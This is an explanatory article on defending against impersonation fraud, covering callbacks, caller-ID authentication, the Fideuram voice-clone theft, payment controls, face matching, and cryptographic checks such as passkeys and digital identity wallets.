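The number for calling back has to come from a source the impostor could not have tampered with, such as the father's own contact list, the back of a bank card or a signed contract. *Truffe bancarie e online* (Camurani, 2026) describes an Italian woman who received a text, apparently from her bank, about a suspicious payment. She rang the number in the text, reached a fraudster she took for a bank employee, and made two instant transfers totalling €9,742.

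Text messages make this mistake easy. The sender of a bulk text can often choose the name that appears at the top, and the phone may then put a fake message in the same thread as the bank's real ones. In December 2024 Giuseppe Adamoli, a former regional politician, received a fake text under the name of his bank, BPER. He told his story in VareseNews' *Giuseppe Adamoli e la truffa del finto sms di banca Bper* (2025) to warn others, and admitted he had nearly fallen for the scam.

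The person checking also has to make sure the first call has ended. On some older landlines, the connection stayed open until the caller hung up too. Criminals stayed on the line, played a dialling tone and "answered" when the victim dialled the bank. Calling back from a different phone avoids this.

Calling a known number can still reach an impostor. In a SIM swap, the impostor persuades or bribes the carrier's staff, or gets into the customer's online account, to have the number moved to a SIM card they hold. The owner's phone loses its signal, and calls and texts go to the impostor. With voice cloning, a father who calls back may hear his daughter's voice, where he once would have heard a stranger's. But a SIM swap takes work on each victim and alerts the owner within hours, so it is better suited to stealing from a company treasurer than to calling a thousand parents. Some carriers will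 tell a bank whether a number has recently moved to a new SIM card, and the bank can then refuse to rely on that number for a few days.

Call forwarding has the same effect with less disruption. An impostor who gets into someone's phone account, or persuades them to dial a code that turns on forwarding, can send their incoming calls elsewhere while their phone still seems to work. Office switchboards can also be set to forward calls, and few people check whether theirs is.

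Confirming by text instead of by voice fails if an impostor has hijacked the messaging account. The messages come from the right name and number and appear below years of genuine conversation. Email has the same weakness. Italy's state police, the Polizia di Stato, describe criminals who took over a mailbox while a company in Trento was selling an expensive industrial machine to a Bosnian customer. They read the correspondence, inserted their own messages and diverted €600,000. If the customer had replied to check the new bank details, the question would have gone to the thieves.

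A second channel helps only if the impostor is unlikely to control both channels. One stolen password often gives access to a company's email, chat and calendar. Text messages, WhatsApp and ordinary calls may all depend on one phone number.

Often nobody answers the call. The boss may be on a flight or asleep in another time zone, and an impostor who has read her calendar can time the request for then. An unanswered call leaves the check incomplete. The check fails if the person making it treats silence as permission or accepts a message explaining that the boss can't talk. For nearly all payments, the safe response is to wait.

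The easiest way to beat a callback is to persuade the target not to make one. The fake finance chief at Arup wrote about confidential transactions, and the fraudsters in Singapore and at Ferrari both wanted their targets to sign non-disclosure agreements. Secrecy gives the target an honourable reason not to consult colleagues, but the target can still ring the person who supposedly made the request, because that person already knows the secret if the request is genuine.

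### What phone networks can vouch for

The number shown on the screen is much weaker evidence of a caller's identity than a callback, though people often treat the two as equivalent. The equipment that places a call also supplies the number to display, and for decades the receiving network showed it without checking. This has honest uses, such as letting a call centre display its company's main number. But impostors can also display a bank's number, then invite the customer to compare it with the one on their card. Ringing that number defeats the trick, because the customer's call goes to the real bank.

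American and Canadian phone companies have had to introduce a system called STIR/SHAKEN since 2021, and France has adopted a similar one. When a customer places a call, the originating company attaches a digital signature covering the calling number, the number dialled and the time. It also gives the call one of three grades. The top grade means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. The middle grade means it knows the customer but not whether they have the right to use the number, and the lowest means only that it knows where the call entered its network. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and may show the recipient a tick or a warning.

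A top grade means that a phone company vouches for the customer's link to the number. It doesn't show who is speaking or whether they are honest, and a fraudster who rents a number normally can get a top grade. Signatures can also be lost when calls pass through older equipment, and many foreign calls never had one, so a missing signature is weak evidence of fraud. The system covers phone calls, but not text-message sender names or WhatsApp calls.

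Since the second half of 2025, Italy's communications regulator has required operators to block calls from abroad that display Italian numbers, except those from Italian mobiles that are actually roaming. This prevents a common way of faking a caller's number, but an impersonator can still use a messaging app or a real Italian number.

### How Fideuram lost its money

In February 2026 fraudsters took €95 million ($108 million) from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank. The newspaper Corriere della Sera broke the story that September, and in *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), Reuters confirmed the outline with two people familiar with the case. The most detailed account, *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), appeared on a little-known website and relies on a seizure decree from the Court of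 Milan. Its dates match those in La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai*, but Reuters doesn't report some of Williams's details, including the unfamiliar phone number.

The target was Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini. At each stage, someone could have made a check that did not depend on recognising a voice or a style.

| What happened | Check available |
|---|---|
| Molesini received a WhatsApp message in the name of Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive, from a number he did not know | Ring Messina on the number Molesini already had |
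| A caller who sounded like Paolo Nastasi, a lawyer Molesini knew, offered to act as intermediary | Ring Nastasi through his firm's switchboard |
| The supposed lawyer sent a confidentiality agreement, a power of attorney and eleven payment instructions on the firm's headed paper | Ask Intesa's legal department whether it had issued the power of attorney |
| Fideuram's head of finance received a WhatsApp message, apparently from the chief executive, announcing that Molesini would request urgent, confidential transfers | Ring the chief executive on a known number |
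| Molesini asked the head of finance to make the transfers | Ask someone at Intesa outside the conversation; a callback to Molesini would have confirmed the request |
| The first €4.98 million left for Portugal | Hold the other payments until Intesa confirmed the deal |

The fake Messina used a pretext that suited the target. Williams reports that his message described a secret purchase of a foreign bank. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), he blamed technical problems that kept Intesa from making the payments itself. A total near €100 million was normal for such a deal and well within the means of a bank that manages €450 billion. Molesini noticed the strange phone number, which was the best clue available, but according to Williams the message's familiar tone and references persuaded him anyway.

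The phone call is one of the clearest reported cases of a cloned voice deceiving someone who knew the speaker. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reports that Molesini recognised the voice of Nastasi, a lawyer, but that the real Nastasi knew nothing about the affair. The press accounts rely on investigators and unnamed sources, and no recording or technical analysis has been published, so it is unclear how good the clone was. Molesini also had no reason to listen critically, because he already expected an intermediary.

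The head of finance was in a harder position. The request he received really came from Molesini, who believed it, so no test of Molesini's identity could have exposed the fraud. The message sent in advance made Molesini's request look like independent confirmation, and each man's belief reinforced the other's.

The first payment went to a Portuguese company's account at Banco BPI on 23 February, the day of the first message. Six more went to other Portuguese companies on 24 February. On 25 February, four payments totalling €42.6 million went to an account in Hong Kong. That day, according to Williams, Banco BPI warned Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious. Reuters and il Giornale report that Fideuram's own controls spotted the problem. Both versions may be right, since Williams describes internal checks after the warning.

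Accounts also differ on how much is missing. Reuters reports about €36 million missing and €53 million recovered, which leaves roughly €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. Williams' figures from the decree add up to about €95 million, with €42.6 million returned from Hong Kong, €13.1 million frozen in Portugal and €39.5 million missing. La Stampa also gives €39.5 million, so that figure is better supported for the time of the decree, which a judge signed in May. Investigators may have traced more money since.

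Fraudsters have used the same technique against other Italian banks. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) describes two more investigations in Milan into frauds that used cloned voices. In one, a bank manager authorised about €24 million of transfers in May 2026, and in the other a smaller bank lost about €2 million. Investigators have not linked the three cases.

This kind of fraud is older than cheap voice cloning. Williams mentions a ring that posed as business executives and persuaded employees to wire money for secret takeovers. One member received a 43-month sentence in the United States in 2018. AI has improved the imitation of a voice the target knows, but the fraud has always depended on the target not calling back to confirm.

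### Four confirmations from one impostor

Molesini received a message, a phone call, emails and legal documents, and his head of finance received a message too. People naturally find it persuasive when several pieces of evidence agree, but the agreement strengthens a case only if an impostor who can fake one piece would still struggle to fake the next.

Suppose a genuine deal would produce each of four confirmations 90% of the time, and an impostor could convincingly fake any one of them 20% of the time. If four unconnected impostors each had to fake one confirmation, all four would succeed 0.16% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). A genuine deal would produce all four about 66% of the time, so the likelihood ratio would be about 410 in favor of a genuine deal.

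Now suppose a single gang tries to fake all four confirmations, and that if it can fake the first, it produces the others as reliably as a genuine deal would. The chance of seeing all four from the gang is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 15%. The ratio falls to 4.5, the same as for one confirmation alone (0.9 ÷ 0.2), so the other three add no evidence.

Language models and voice clones make real cases more like the second calculation. Impersonating a chief executive, a lawyer and a law firm's back office used to take several people or one very versatile one. Now a single operator can play every part and keep the stories consistent. The strength of a confirmation therefore depends mainly on who started the contact. One outgoing call to a number the target already had is stronger evidence than any number of incoming calls.

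### Calls in the minister's name

The 2025 ransom calls in the name of Guido Crosetto, the Italian defence minister, worked on people who had less to check the callers against. Some callers posed as members of his staff, and some of the calls reportedly appeared to come from government offices in Rome. Massimo Moratti complained to prosecutors, as did the Beretta family and the Aleotti family, who are shareholders in the drug company Menarini, according to L'Unione Sarda's *The scam in the name of Crosetto*.

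Molesini could have called Messina directly. A businessman without the minister's private number could have called the ministry's published number and asked for his office. That takes longer and feels presumptuous when a minister has just asked for discreet help with hostages, and the number on the screen made it seem unnecessary. Authenticating caller numbers would have helped more in this case than at Fideuram, where the message came from an unfamiliar number rather than a forged one.

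Direct contact helped expose the fraud. By Crosetto's account, a friend in business rang him to ask about a call from his office, and another businessman learned the truth when he reached the minister after paying. Moratti had sent two transfers of just over €470,000 each to a Dutch account. L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto* reports that the authorities blocked and recovered the money.

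### Controls that don't depend on recognising anyone

Payment controls can stop a fraud even after the impostor has convinced everyone. Each one has its own blind spot.

**A second approver** helps if they confirm the request independently. Suppose each approver misses one fake in five. If they check separately, one fake in 25 gets past both, but if the second only confirms that the first agreed, one in five gets through. Fideuram's head of finance needed his own way to reach Messina and the authority to refuse a chairman who was in a hurry.

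**A delay** gives people time to think, reach the boss after a flight, or mention the supposed deal to someone who knows it isn't real. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Instant transfers take that time away, as the woman who rang the false bank number found.

Fideuram recovered all €42.6 million that it sent on the day of the alarm. Of the roughly €52.6 million it sent on the two days before, only €13.1 million, about a quarter, was still there to freeze. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the money went to different countries and banks. Delaying every payment would not have been enough by itself, because the payments themselves made Banco BPI suspicious. Limiting the first payment to any new recipient, and holding the rest until someone confirmed the deal, would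 have reduced the amount at risk from €95 million to about €5 million.

**A payee check** compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the receiving bank, which replies that they match, nearly match or don't match. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this for euro transfers since October 2025, and most British banks introduced it earlier. The check works well against invoice fraud that diverts a payment to another account. The money for the Trento machine went to the account of a company in Bologna, so a customer who had entered the seller's name would have seen a mismatch, provided both banks supported the check.

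The payee check doesn't help when the impostor supplies both the name and the number. Fideuram's payments went to companies it had never heard of, and an account in such a company's name would have matched. UIF (2026), Italy's financial intelligence unit, reports that banks have also found accounts in the names of invented people and real people who did not know about them. For those accounts, a match shows only that the name the criminals gave is the name on the account.

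**Payment monitoring** looks for unusual patterns, such as a new recipient, an odd amount or money that moves on within minutes of arriving. The receiving bank is often better placed to spot them, because it can see that a little-used account has suddenly taken in €5 million. In Fideuram's own systems, the transfers appeared as payments of a plausible size for the bank, made on the instructions of its chairman and head of finance.

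Monitoring also tends to end with a question to the customer, which a deceived customer will answer wrongly. Intesa Sanpaolo warns its customers about callers who pose as the bank's fraud team, send them to a branch "urgently" and coach them by phone while they transfer their savings. The clerk sees the real customer with real documents. The bank advises customers to hang up and contact it directly or ask a trusted person for help, which would also have saved Fideuram.

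People can follow a rule about the request itself without judging whether the caller is real. ABI, the Italian banking association, tells the public that no bank or police force will ever ask them to move money to another account, so anyone who remembers this can refuse such a request. Companies can make similar rules, such as forbidding anyone, including the chairman, to order a payment to a new recipient over a messaging app.

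Banks cause some of the confusion by ringing customers without warning and asking them to prove who they are. Hanging up on a genuine call does little harm if the bank makes it easy to ring back. Some banking apps now show whether the bank is on the phone to the customer at that moment, which lets the customer check the call through a channel that a scam caller doesn't control.

### How often people call back

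There seem to be no reliable figures on how often people make callbacks, or on what share of frauds they stop. News reports can't supply them, because successful callbacks rarely become news. If a clerk calls the finance director and learns that she sent no email, the company loses nothing and has little reason to tell anyone, whereas a loss that happens because nobody called may end up in court.

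At Arup, in Singapore and in the Crosetto affair, a victim discovered the fraud by contacting the real organisation or person, but only after the money had gone. No account of the large frauds described here mentions a SIM swap or a diverted call, and criminals seem to have found it easier to prevent the call than to intercept it. However, reported cases can't include victims whose callbacks reached an impostor and reassured them.

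For an organisation, making callbacks routine matters more than making them harder to intercept. Suppose staff call back on half of all risky requests, and one callback in 100 reaches an impostor who has taken over the line. About 50.5% of fake requests would get through. A perfectly secure line would reduce that only to 50%, while calling back every time on the same imperfect line would reduce it to 1%.

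People who call back only when they feel suspicious are relying on the judgment that voice clones and fluent writing are designed to fool. A company can instead require a callback for every new recipient and every change of bank details, and set its payment system to hold the money until a second person has logged the call. Staff may still log calls they never made, so managers have to test the rule occasionally with fake requests.

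A callback costs little compared with a large payment. If it takes €10 of somebody's time and catches nine fakes in ten, the formula for when checking is worthwhile gives a threshold of about one fake in 450,000 requests for a €5 million payment. For a €20 repayment to a friend, more than half of such requests would have to be fake. Small frauds in a friend's name will therefore keep working long after companies have learned to call back and confirm payments.

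## Meeting in person

A callback fails if the impostor controls the phone line. A face-to-face meeting doesn't rely on the line or any other equipment that software could feed with a fake. What a meeting proves depends on whether you already know the person. A mother who opens the door to her son can see him from every angle, hear him without a microphone and hug him, which settles who he is unless he has an identical twin. A bank clerk who has never met the customer learns only that a human being is at the counter, and has to get the name from a document or a record.

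### Why turning up is expensive

An automated call costs an estimated 39 cents, according to the 2024 phone-scam study, so $100 pays for about 250 calls, which can all take place in the same minute. A person who visits bank branches under a false name can be in only one at a time and might manage five a day. Visiting twice as many branches takes twice as many days or people.

An impostor at the counter can also be arrested, which changes the calculation in Fearon's model. Suppose he carries a lookalike's passport and gets past the clerk 14% of the time, the rate in a test of passport officers described below. Suppose also that each attempt costs him $500 and that he would pay $20,000 to avoid the consequences of each refusal. He then needs a prize of more than $126,000 to profit on average. A caller in another country with the same 14% chance and no fear of arrest needs about $3. The $500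 and $20,000 are invented, but the example shows why meeting in person protects an ordinary savings account much better than it protects a house or a company's treasury.

### Recognising someone you know

Noyes and Jenkins report in *Deliberate disguise in facial image comparison* that people who know a face match it very accurately, while strangers often make mistakes even with two pictures side by side. In their longer paper, *Deliberate Disguise*, they found that disguises worked less well on viewers who knew the faces, and that passing for someone else, as an impostor must, is harder than avoiding recognition.

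You know most acquaintances better than a stranger but less well than a son. You might not notice if someone roughly similar came in place of a supplier you met once at a conference, or a cousin you last saw as a child. But in a meeting you can talk for an hour about the conference or the family, and the other person has to answer without software, unless someone is prompting them through an earpiece.

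### Matching a face to a document

A clerk who does not know the customer compares a face with a photograph, and people are surprisingly bad at this. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at their own desks in the Sydney Passport Office. The officers had ten seconds to compare each student who walked up with a photograph on a laptop. Half the photographs showed the student, and half showed whichever other student looked most similar. The officers rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of 6.7 (94 ÷ 14).

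That is better than anyone did by listening to voices, but the test was easier than the real job because the photographs were only a few days old and the lookalikes came from a small, varied group of students. In a follow-up, 27 officers and 38 students compared new photographs with ones that were two years old or came from official documents. They accepted 70.9% of the genuine pairs and 10.6% of the false ones. The ratio of those rates is again about 6.7, but a clerk with the same error rates would turn away about three in ten genuine customers. If one visitor in a hundred were an impostor, about seven in eight refusals would be false alarms even at the lower error rates of the live test. A refusal should therefore lead to more questions before anyone calls the police.

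Officers with 20 years in the job did no better than recent recruits, and on a standard face-matching test the officers averaged 79.2%, against 81.3% for the general public. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely find out whether a decision was right, so they have little chance to learn. Individual scores ranged from below 70% to 100%, and the researchers recommend choosing staff for their ability. *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (Ramon and Vowels, 2026) supports this with data from the Berlin police, where officers identified as exceptional in laboratory tests also did better on real police images. Forensic facial examiners outperform the public too, according to *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, but banks can't put one at every counter.

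Software is the more practical help. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that people, including professionals, commonly make errors 10–20% of the time in good conditions, and that the best programs beat most people on high-quality images. Those programs still fail in poor light or with poor pictures, so a human has to handle the doubtful cases. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that hurried checkers rely more on the software's answer. A clerk with a long queue may therefore add little to that answer, although the clerk can still see whether the customer is wearing a mask.

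### Lookalikes and masks

Good security printing has made crude passport forgeries hard to pass. *Detecting morphed passport photos* explains that fraudsters have turned to genuine passports obtained by deception. In the simplest version, a confederate renews their own passport but submits a photo of a fraudster who looks like them. A morph, which blends two faces into one picture, makes this easier because it resembles both people. The authorities then print a real passport with a real chip, so examining the document more closely reveals nothing. Only the face can reveal the fraud, and a person matching faces is the weakest part of the check.

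A silicone mask lets an impostor alter the face instead of the photograph. In the best-known case, a young Asian man took the passport of an elderly white man, put on a mask and passed several identity checks at Hong Kong airport. He was caught only because he took the mask off during the flight to Canada and another passenger told the crew. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues recreated the situation at the Science Museum in London (*Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task*, 2020). Fifty-four visitors acted as passport officers while a man in an off-the-shelf mask sat two metres away.

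When asked for any reason to refuse him entry, 13% mentioned a mask. After reading that some travellers that evening were fraudsters in masks, 10% still said he was not wearing one. People who were good at matching faces were no better at spotting the mask. Of the visitors who saw a passport photograph of a real man resembling the mask, 8% accepted the match. That was about two of roughly 27 people, and the mask had not been made to look like the man in the photograph, so the result is weak evidence of what a custom mask could do.

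*More human than human* counted dozens of criminal cases involving such masks by 2019. Using one to impersonate a particular, well-known person face to face is much harder. The gang that used a mask to impersonate a French government minister and took €80 million from business leaders did so over video calls, where the victims could not move around to see the mask from other angles.

### Couriers who collect gold

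Criminals do turn up in person when the sum is large enough and they don't have to pass as a specific person. In January 2024 the FBI described a fraud in which a caller posing as a technician or government official tells the victim, often an older person, that hackers have reached their accounts. The victim converts savings into cash or gold for safekeeping, and a courier collects it from their home. Victims lost more than $55 million this way between May and December 2023. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists about 725 complaints and $311.8 million in losses, or around $430,000 per complaint. The average for all internet crime reported to the FBI that year was $20,699. These figures include only reported cases, so the real losses are probably higher.

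The couriers even offer an identity check. According to the FBI's *Scammers Use Couriers to Collect Cash in Cryptocurrency Investment Scams* (2026), the fraudster gives the victim the serial number of a dollar bill, or a password, and the courier shows the matching bill at the door. The serial number is an excellent shared secret because a random thief could not guess it. The match proves that the courier works for the person on the phone, which reassures the victim even though they were wrong to trust that person.

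According to the same FBI warning, criminals accept the expense because banks had begun to refuse suspicious transfers. The fraudsters then told victims that the investment firm needed cash. The courier also carries nearly all the risk of arrest, while the organiser may be in another country. A gang that collects $430,000 at a time can pay for travel and tolerate the occasional arrest of a courier. Since nobody at the door can verify the story, the useful protection is a rule about the request itself. The FBI says that the US government and legitimate businesses never ask people to buy gold.

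### Robots that look like someone

A robot with a particular person's face would remove the need for a willing human to impersonate them in person. In *RoboFake* (October 2026), Chen and Xu asked whether existing defences were ready for such a robot. They ran nine publicly available detectors on existing footage of a talking robot face that is plainly not human. They did not build a robot or test whether people would be fooled. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot Learned Expressions From YouTube, And The Results Are Terrifying* describes what appears to be the robot in that footage, which has 26 motors in its face and learned to move its lips by watching itself in a mirror and studying online videos.

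Six of the nine models were deepfake detectors, set so that they wrongly flagged 5% of genuine faces in a standard collection. Three flagged 97–100% of the robot images, one flagged 47%, and two flagged fewer than 7%. After ordinary image compression, the detector that had flagged 47% flagged 9%, and one of the top three flagged 33%. The other three models were built for liveness checks. One caught every image of the physical robot but also flagged 14% of real people whose video had gone through similar processing. Another caught 98% of the images in one set of recordings and none in a different recording of the same robot.

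Chen and Xu conclude that the successful detectors were reacting to odd-looking faces. When the researchers hid everything except the face, three of the six deepfake detectors rated the filmed robot as more fake than a computer-generated video of it, which makes no sense if the detectors were looking for signs of editing. The footage covered one robot speaking three sentences, so the percentages would probably change with another robot, but the reasoning is more likely to hold. As robot faces improve, detectors that rely on oddness will miss more of them.

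Robots that look human matter first for video calls. Checking that the picture comes from a genuine camera wouldn't expose a robot in front of a webcam, because the camera is genuine. Asking the caller to turn their head or cover their mouth wouldn't expose it either if the robot can make the movement, since a solid face doesn't glitch. Chen and Xu suggest looking for signs of life instead, such as the slight colour changes that blood flow causes in skin but not in silicone.

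Companies already sell some of the parts. In June, the Chinese robot maker UBTECH launched a line of lifelike companions priced from 119,800 yuan (about $17,800), and it plans to donate 100 that recreate the faces and voices of chosen individuals (UBTECH, 2026). The cheapest model moves only its head, eyes and mouth and runs for up to four hours (Humanoid Guide, *UBTech prices U1 humanoid companion from about $17,600*). The top models cost more than $130,000, and a Tom's Guide reviewer still found the range uncanny (*Meet the mass-produced humanoid robot that wants to steal your face*, 2026). A rival robot, Moya, has warm skin and costs about $173,000 (TechRadar, *The world's first 'biomimetic AI robot' just strolled in*, 2026). Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University has had an android copy of himself for years, and *This professor asked his robot clone about the future* (Kageyama, 2026) describes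 a conversation between the two at a Tokyo conference in May.

Robot bodies seem to be more convincing than robot faces. In November 2025 the carmaker Xpeng cut open a robot on stage to prove that there was no person inside, because it walked so naturally (Hughes, 2025, *Chinese company's new humanoid robot moves so smoothly*). To pass as a particular man in front of his wife, a robot would need to match his walk, hands, skin, glances and conversation all at once, at arm's length, for as long as she cared to look. No robot on sale comes close, and one seems unlikely before the mid-2030s, though that date is a guess about a fast-moving field. A seated robot that passes for someone on a blurry video call could arrive within a few years. Criminals may not bother with either, because a live face swap is far cheaper on a call, and a hired human with a lookalike's passport is cheaper at a counter.

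### Who has gone back to meeting in person

Employers and examiners have been returning to in-person interviews and exams since 2025, mainly because candidates were using AI to cheat. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in June 2025 that the company would introduce at least one in-person interview to make sure applicants knew the fundamentals. ACCA, an international accountancy body, stopped most remote exams in March 2026 because cheating had outpaced its safeguards. The Law School Admission Council moved most sittings of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, to test centres from August 2026. An invigilator can see what is on the desk but still has to match each candidate to a photograph, so may miss a well-chosen lookalike.

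Impersonation is a more direct concern in remote hiring. In January 2025, after North Korean workers were found using stolen American identities, the FBI advised employers to do as much of their hiring and onboarding as possible in person.

Notaries have mostly moved away from meeting in person. More than 40 US states let them witness signatures by video, and a 2019 EU directive makes member states offer online company formation, with a personal appearance required only where officials suspect a false identity. Banks have fewer branches where they could go back to checking customers in person. The consumer group Which? counts more than 6,000 British branch closures since 2015.

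In March 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced that people who could not prove their identity online would have to visit an office to claim benefits or change their bank details. Groups representing older and disabled people objected, and in April the agency let people continue to claim by phone but kept the rule for bank details. The compromise makes sense under Fearon's formula. If a visit costs someone $100 in travel and lost work, and prevents nine in ten frauds of $2,000, it is worth requiring only when more than about one request in 18 is fake. With the same assumptions, the threshold for the sale of a $400,000 house is one in 3,600.

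Individual costs vary widely around the $100 average. A customer who lives two streets from the office may spend ten minutes, while someone on a remote island, in a wheelchair or working abroad may need a day's journey, a hired carer or a flight. The LSAT's organisers still allow remote sittings for some candidates with medical needs or extreme difficulty in travelling, so an impostor has a reason to claim one of these exemptions. Offering in-person checks closer to home removes the need for an exemption for some people. Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, lets people who can't prove their identity online show their documents at a post office. People who are housebound or overseas would still need a home visit, a consulate or a check that works at a distance.

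## Checks based on cryptographic keys

Checks based on cryptographic keys work at a distance and don't depend on how anyone looks, sounds or writes. A device proves that it holds a key by producing a digital signature.

When a customer sets up a key with her bank, her phone generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key and sends the bank the public key, which anyone can safely know. To check that it is dealing with her phone, the bank sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The phone combines the challenge with the private key to make a signature. The bank uses the public key to confirm that the signature came from the matching private key.

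RSA, a signature method from the 1970s, shows how this works with numbers small enough to check by hand. Multiplying the prime numbers 3 and 11 gives 33. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. Suppose the bank's challenge is 5.

signature = remainder when 5⁷ (78,125) is divided by 33 = 14

check = remainder when 14³ (2,744) is divided by 33 = 5

The check gives back the challenge, so the bank accepts the signature. The number 7 works because 7 × 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can therefore work out the private key. Real RSA keys use a product of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to split in a reasonable time. Many newer systems use elliptic curves instead, which allow shorter keys, but the exchange of challenge and signature is the same.

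A voice clone alone cannot pass a cryptographic check, because an impostor who sounds exactly like the customer must still sign a number the bank has just generated, using the customer's key. Replaying an earlier signature fails because the number is different each time. The impostor must instead control the customer's device, persuade the bank to accept a different key, or get the customer to sign for them.

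### Passkeys

A passkey is a key pair that a phone, computer or small plug-in device creates for one account on one website. The owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN, which the device checks without sending it to the site.

Passkeys protect people who can't tell a false website from a real one. Suppose a customer follows a link in a fraudulent text to a perfect copy of her bank's sign-in page, at an address that differs by one letter. Her device stores each passkey under the address of the site it was made for. The browser passes the device the false site's actual address, and the device has no passkey for it. Forwarding a genuine challenge from the bank doesn't help the impostor, because the signature also covers the address, and the bank rejects a signature made for a different one. A one-time code sent by text lacks this protection, because the customer can type it into the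 false page and the impostor can enter it at the real bank seconds later.

A successful sign-in shows that the person signing in can unlock an enrolled device. It doesn't establish that person's legal name or help a mother check whether a caller is her son. But a bank can use the same method during a call by asking the customer to approve a request in its app.

The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group that runs the passkey standard, estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in use. Expert Insights' *Passkeys Are Twice As Successful As Other Authentication Methods, Says FIDO* (2025) reported about 3 billion in the autumn of 2025. In the Alliance's survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75% had enabled a passkey on at least one account, but only 49% used them regularly when available. The Alliance promotes passkeys and surveyed people online, so its figures probably overstate how widely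 passkeys are used.

Most of these accounts can still be accessed another way. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) acknowledges that passwords remain widely used alongside passkeys, and 57% of the 1,400 organisations surveyed still relied mainly on sign-in credentials that a fake website can capture. An impostor will choose the password and texted code if a site accepts them in place of a passkey.

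Apple, Google and independent password managers copy many passkeys between a person's devices, so that losing a phone doesn't lock the owner out of every account. Anyone who takes over the account used for copying may get the keys. NIST's 2025 guidelines allow copied keys at the middle of three levels of assurance, but the top level requires a key that can't leave its device.

### Verifying contacts in messaging apps

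For conversations between people, the nearest equivalent is contact verification in messaging apps. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) explains how Signal does it. Each user's phone creates a key pair and sends the public key to Signal, which keeps a directory linking phone numbers and usernames to keys. A sender's phone looks up the recipient's key there and uses it to encrypt the message. Anyone who secretly replaced the recipient's key in the directory with their own could read the message, alter it and pass it on.

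Two friends can rule this out by meeting and scanning a code on each other's phones. Since August 2026, Signal has also offered an automatic check. Signal records every change to the directory in a permanent log, and two outside companies, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits, confirm that nobody has rewritten earlier entries or shown different versions to different people. Each phone regularly looks up its own entry. The log's index lets a phone halve the search at every step, so it checks at most 30 entries in a log of a billion.

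Apple's Messages has similar automatic checks and also lets people compare a short code. On Android, Google offers a tool that scans a contact's code. According to 9to5Google, a contact loses verified status if somebody takes over their number and uses it on another device. This addresses SIM swaps, which can defeat a callback. A father who has scanned his daughter's code would see that messages from her number no longer come from her phone.

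If every new phone triggered a warning, users would see mostly false alarms. Suppose each contact changes phones every three years, and criminals hijack one contact in 10,000 each year. A user would see about 3,300 false warnings for each real one, and would soon ignore them all. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* (2023) describes a way to reduce false warnings. Each account has one long-lasting key, which the owner's devices share securely and use to sign the key of each new device. Users then see a warning when a contact moves to a different account, but not when the contact buys a new phone.

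Verification confirms the key but not who is typing. Yen says the automatic check doesn't establish who controls an account, so it would miss an impostor who had taken the account over completely. Google's *Android System Key Verifier* does not support tablets or Android Go, the version for cheap phones, and Apple warns users only when both parties have turned the feature on. There seem to be no published figures on how many people have ever verified a contact. The check is free and would serve close relatives and colleagues well, but they have to set it up before an emergency.

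### Passport chips

The chip in a modern passport holds the printed details and the photograph, with a digital signature from the issuing country. If a forger replaces the photograph, the signature no longer matches. Copying the whole chip would preserve the signature. To detect copies, many chips also hold a private key that a copier can't read, and they use it to answer challenges from the passport reader. This feature is optional under the standard set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. Well over a hundred countries issue passports with chips, and more than a billion are in circulation.

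Most recent phones can read a passport's chip, so a bank can remotely obtain the picture that the passport office signed instead of relying on a photograph of the page. But the chip proves only that a country issued this document with this picture. The bank still has to match the picture to a live face, which has the weaknesses of remote liveness checks. If the passport office signed a morphed photograph, the signature is still valid.

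### Digital identity wallets

A digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds signed versions of official documents. The state signs the holder's details together with the public key of the holder's phone. When a bank asks for proof of identity, the phone sends the signed details and signs a fresh challenge from the bank. The bank checks the state's signature to confirm the details, and the phone's signature to confirm that the details haven't come from a stolen copy.

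The holder can also reveal one detail without the others. The state combines each detail, such as her name or date of birth, with a random number, scrambles the result irreversibly, and signs the list of scrambled values. To prove that she is over 18, the holder reveals the "over 18" entry and its random number. The shop scrambles them the same way and checks that the result is in the signed list. It can't recover the other details from their scrambled values.

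The EU has the most ambitious plan. A regulation that took effect on 20 May 2024, described in the European Commission's *New round of EU Digital Identity Wallet implementing regulations adopted*, requires every member state to offer at least one digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. Most countries will miss that deadline. The EU's cybersecurity agency said early in the year that no wallet had been deployed or certified, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. In May, Euractiv reported that Germany, France, Spain and Poland were among the countries complaining of "fundamental problems" with draft technical rules.

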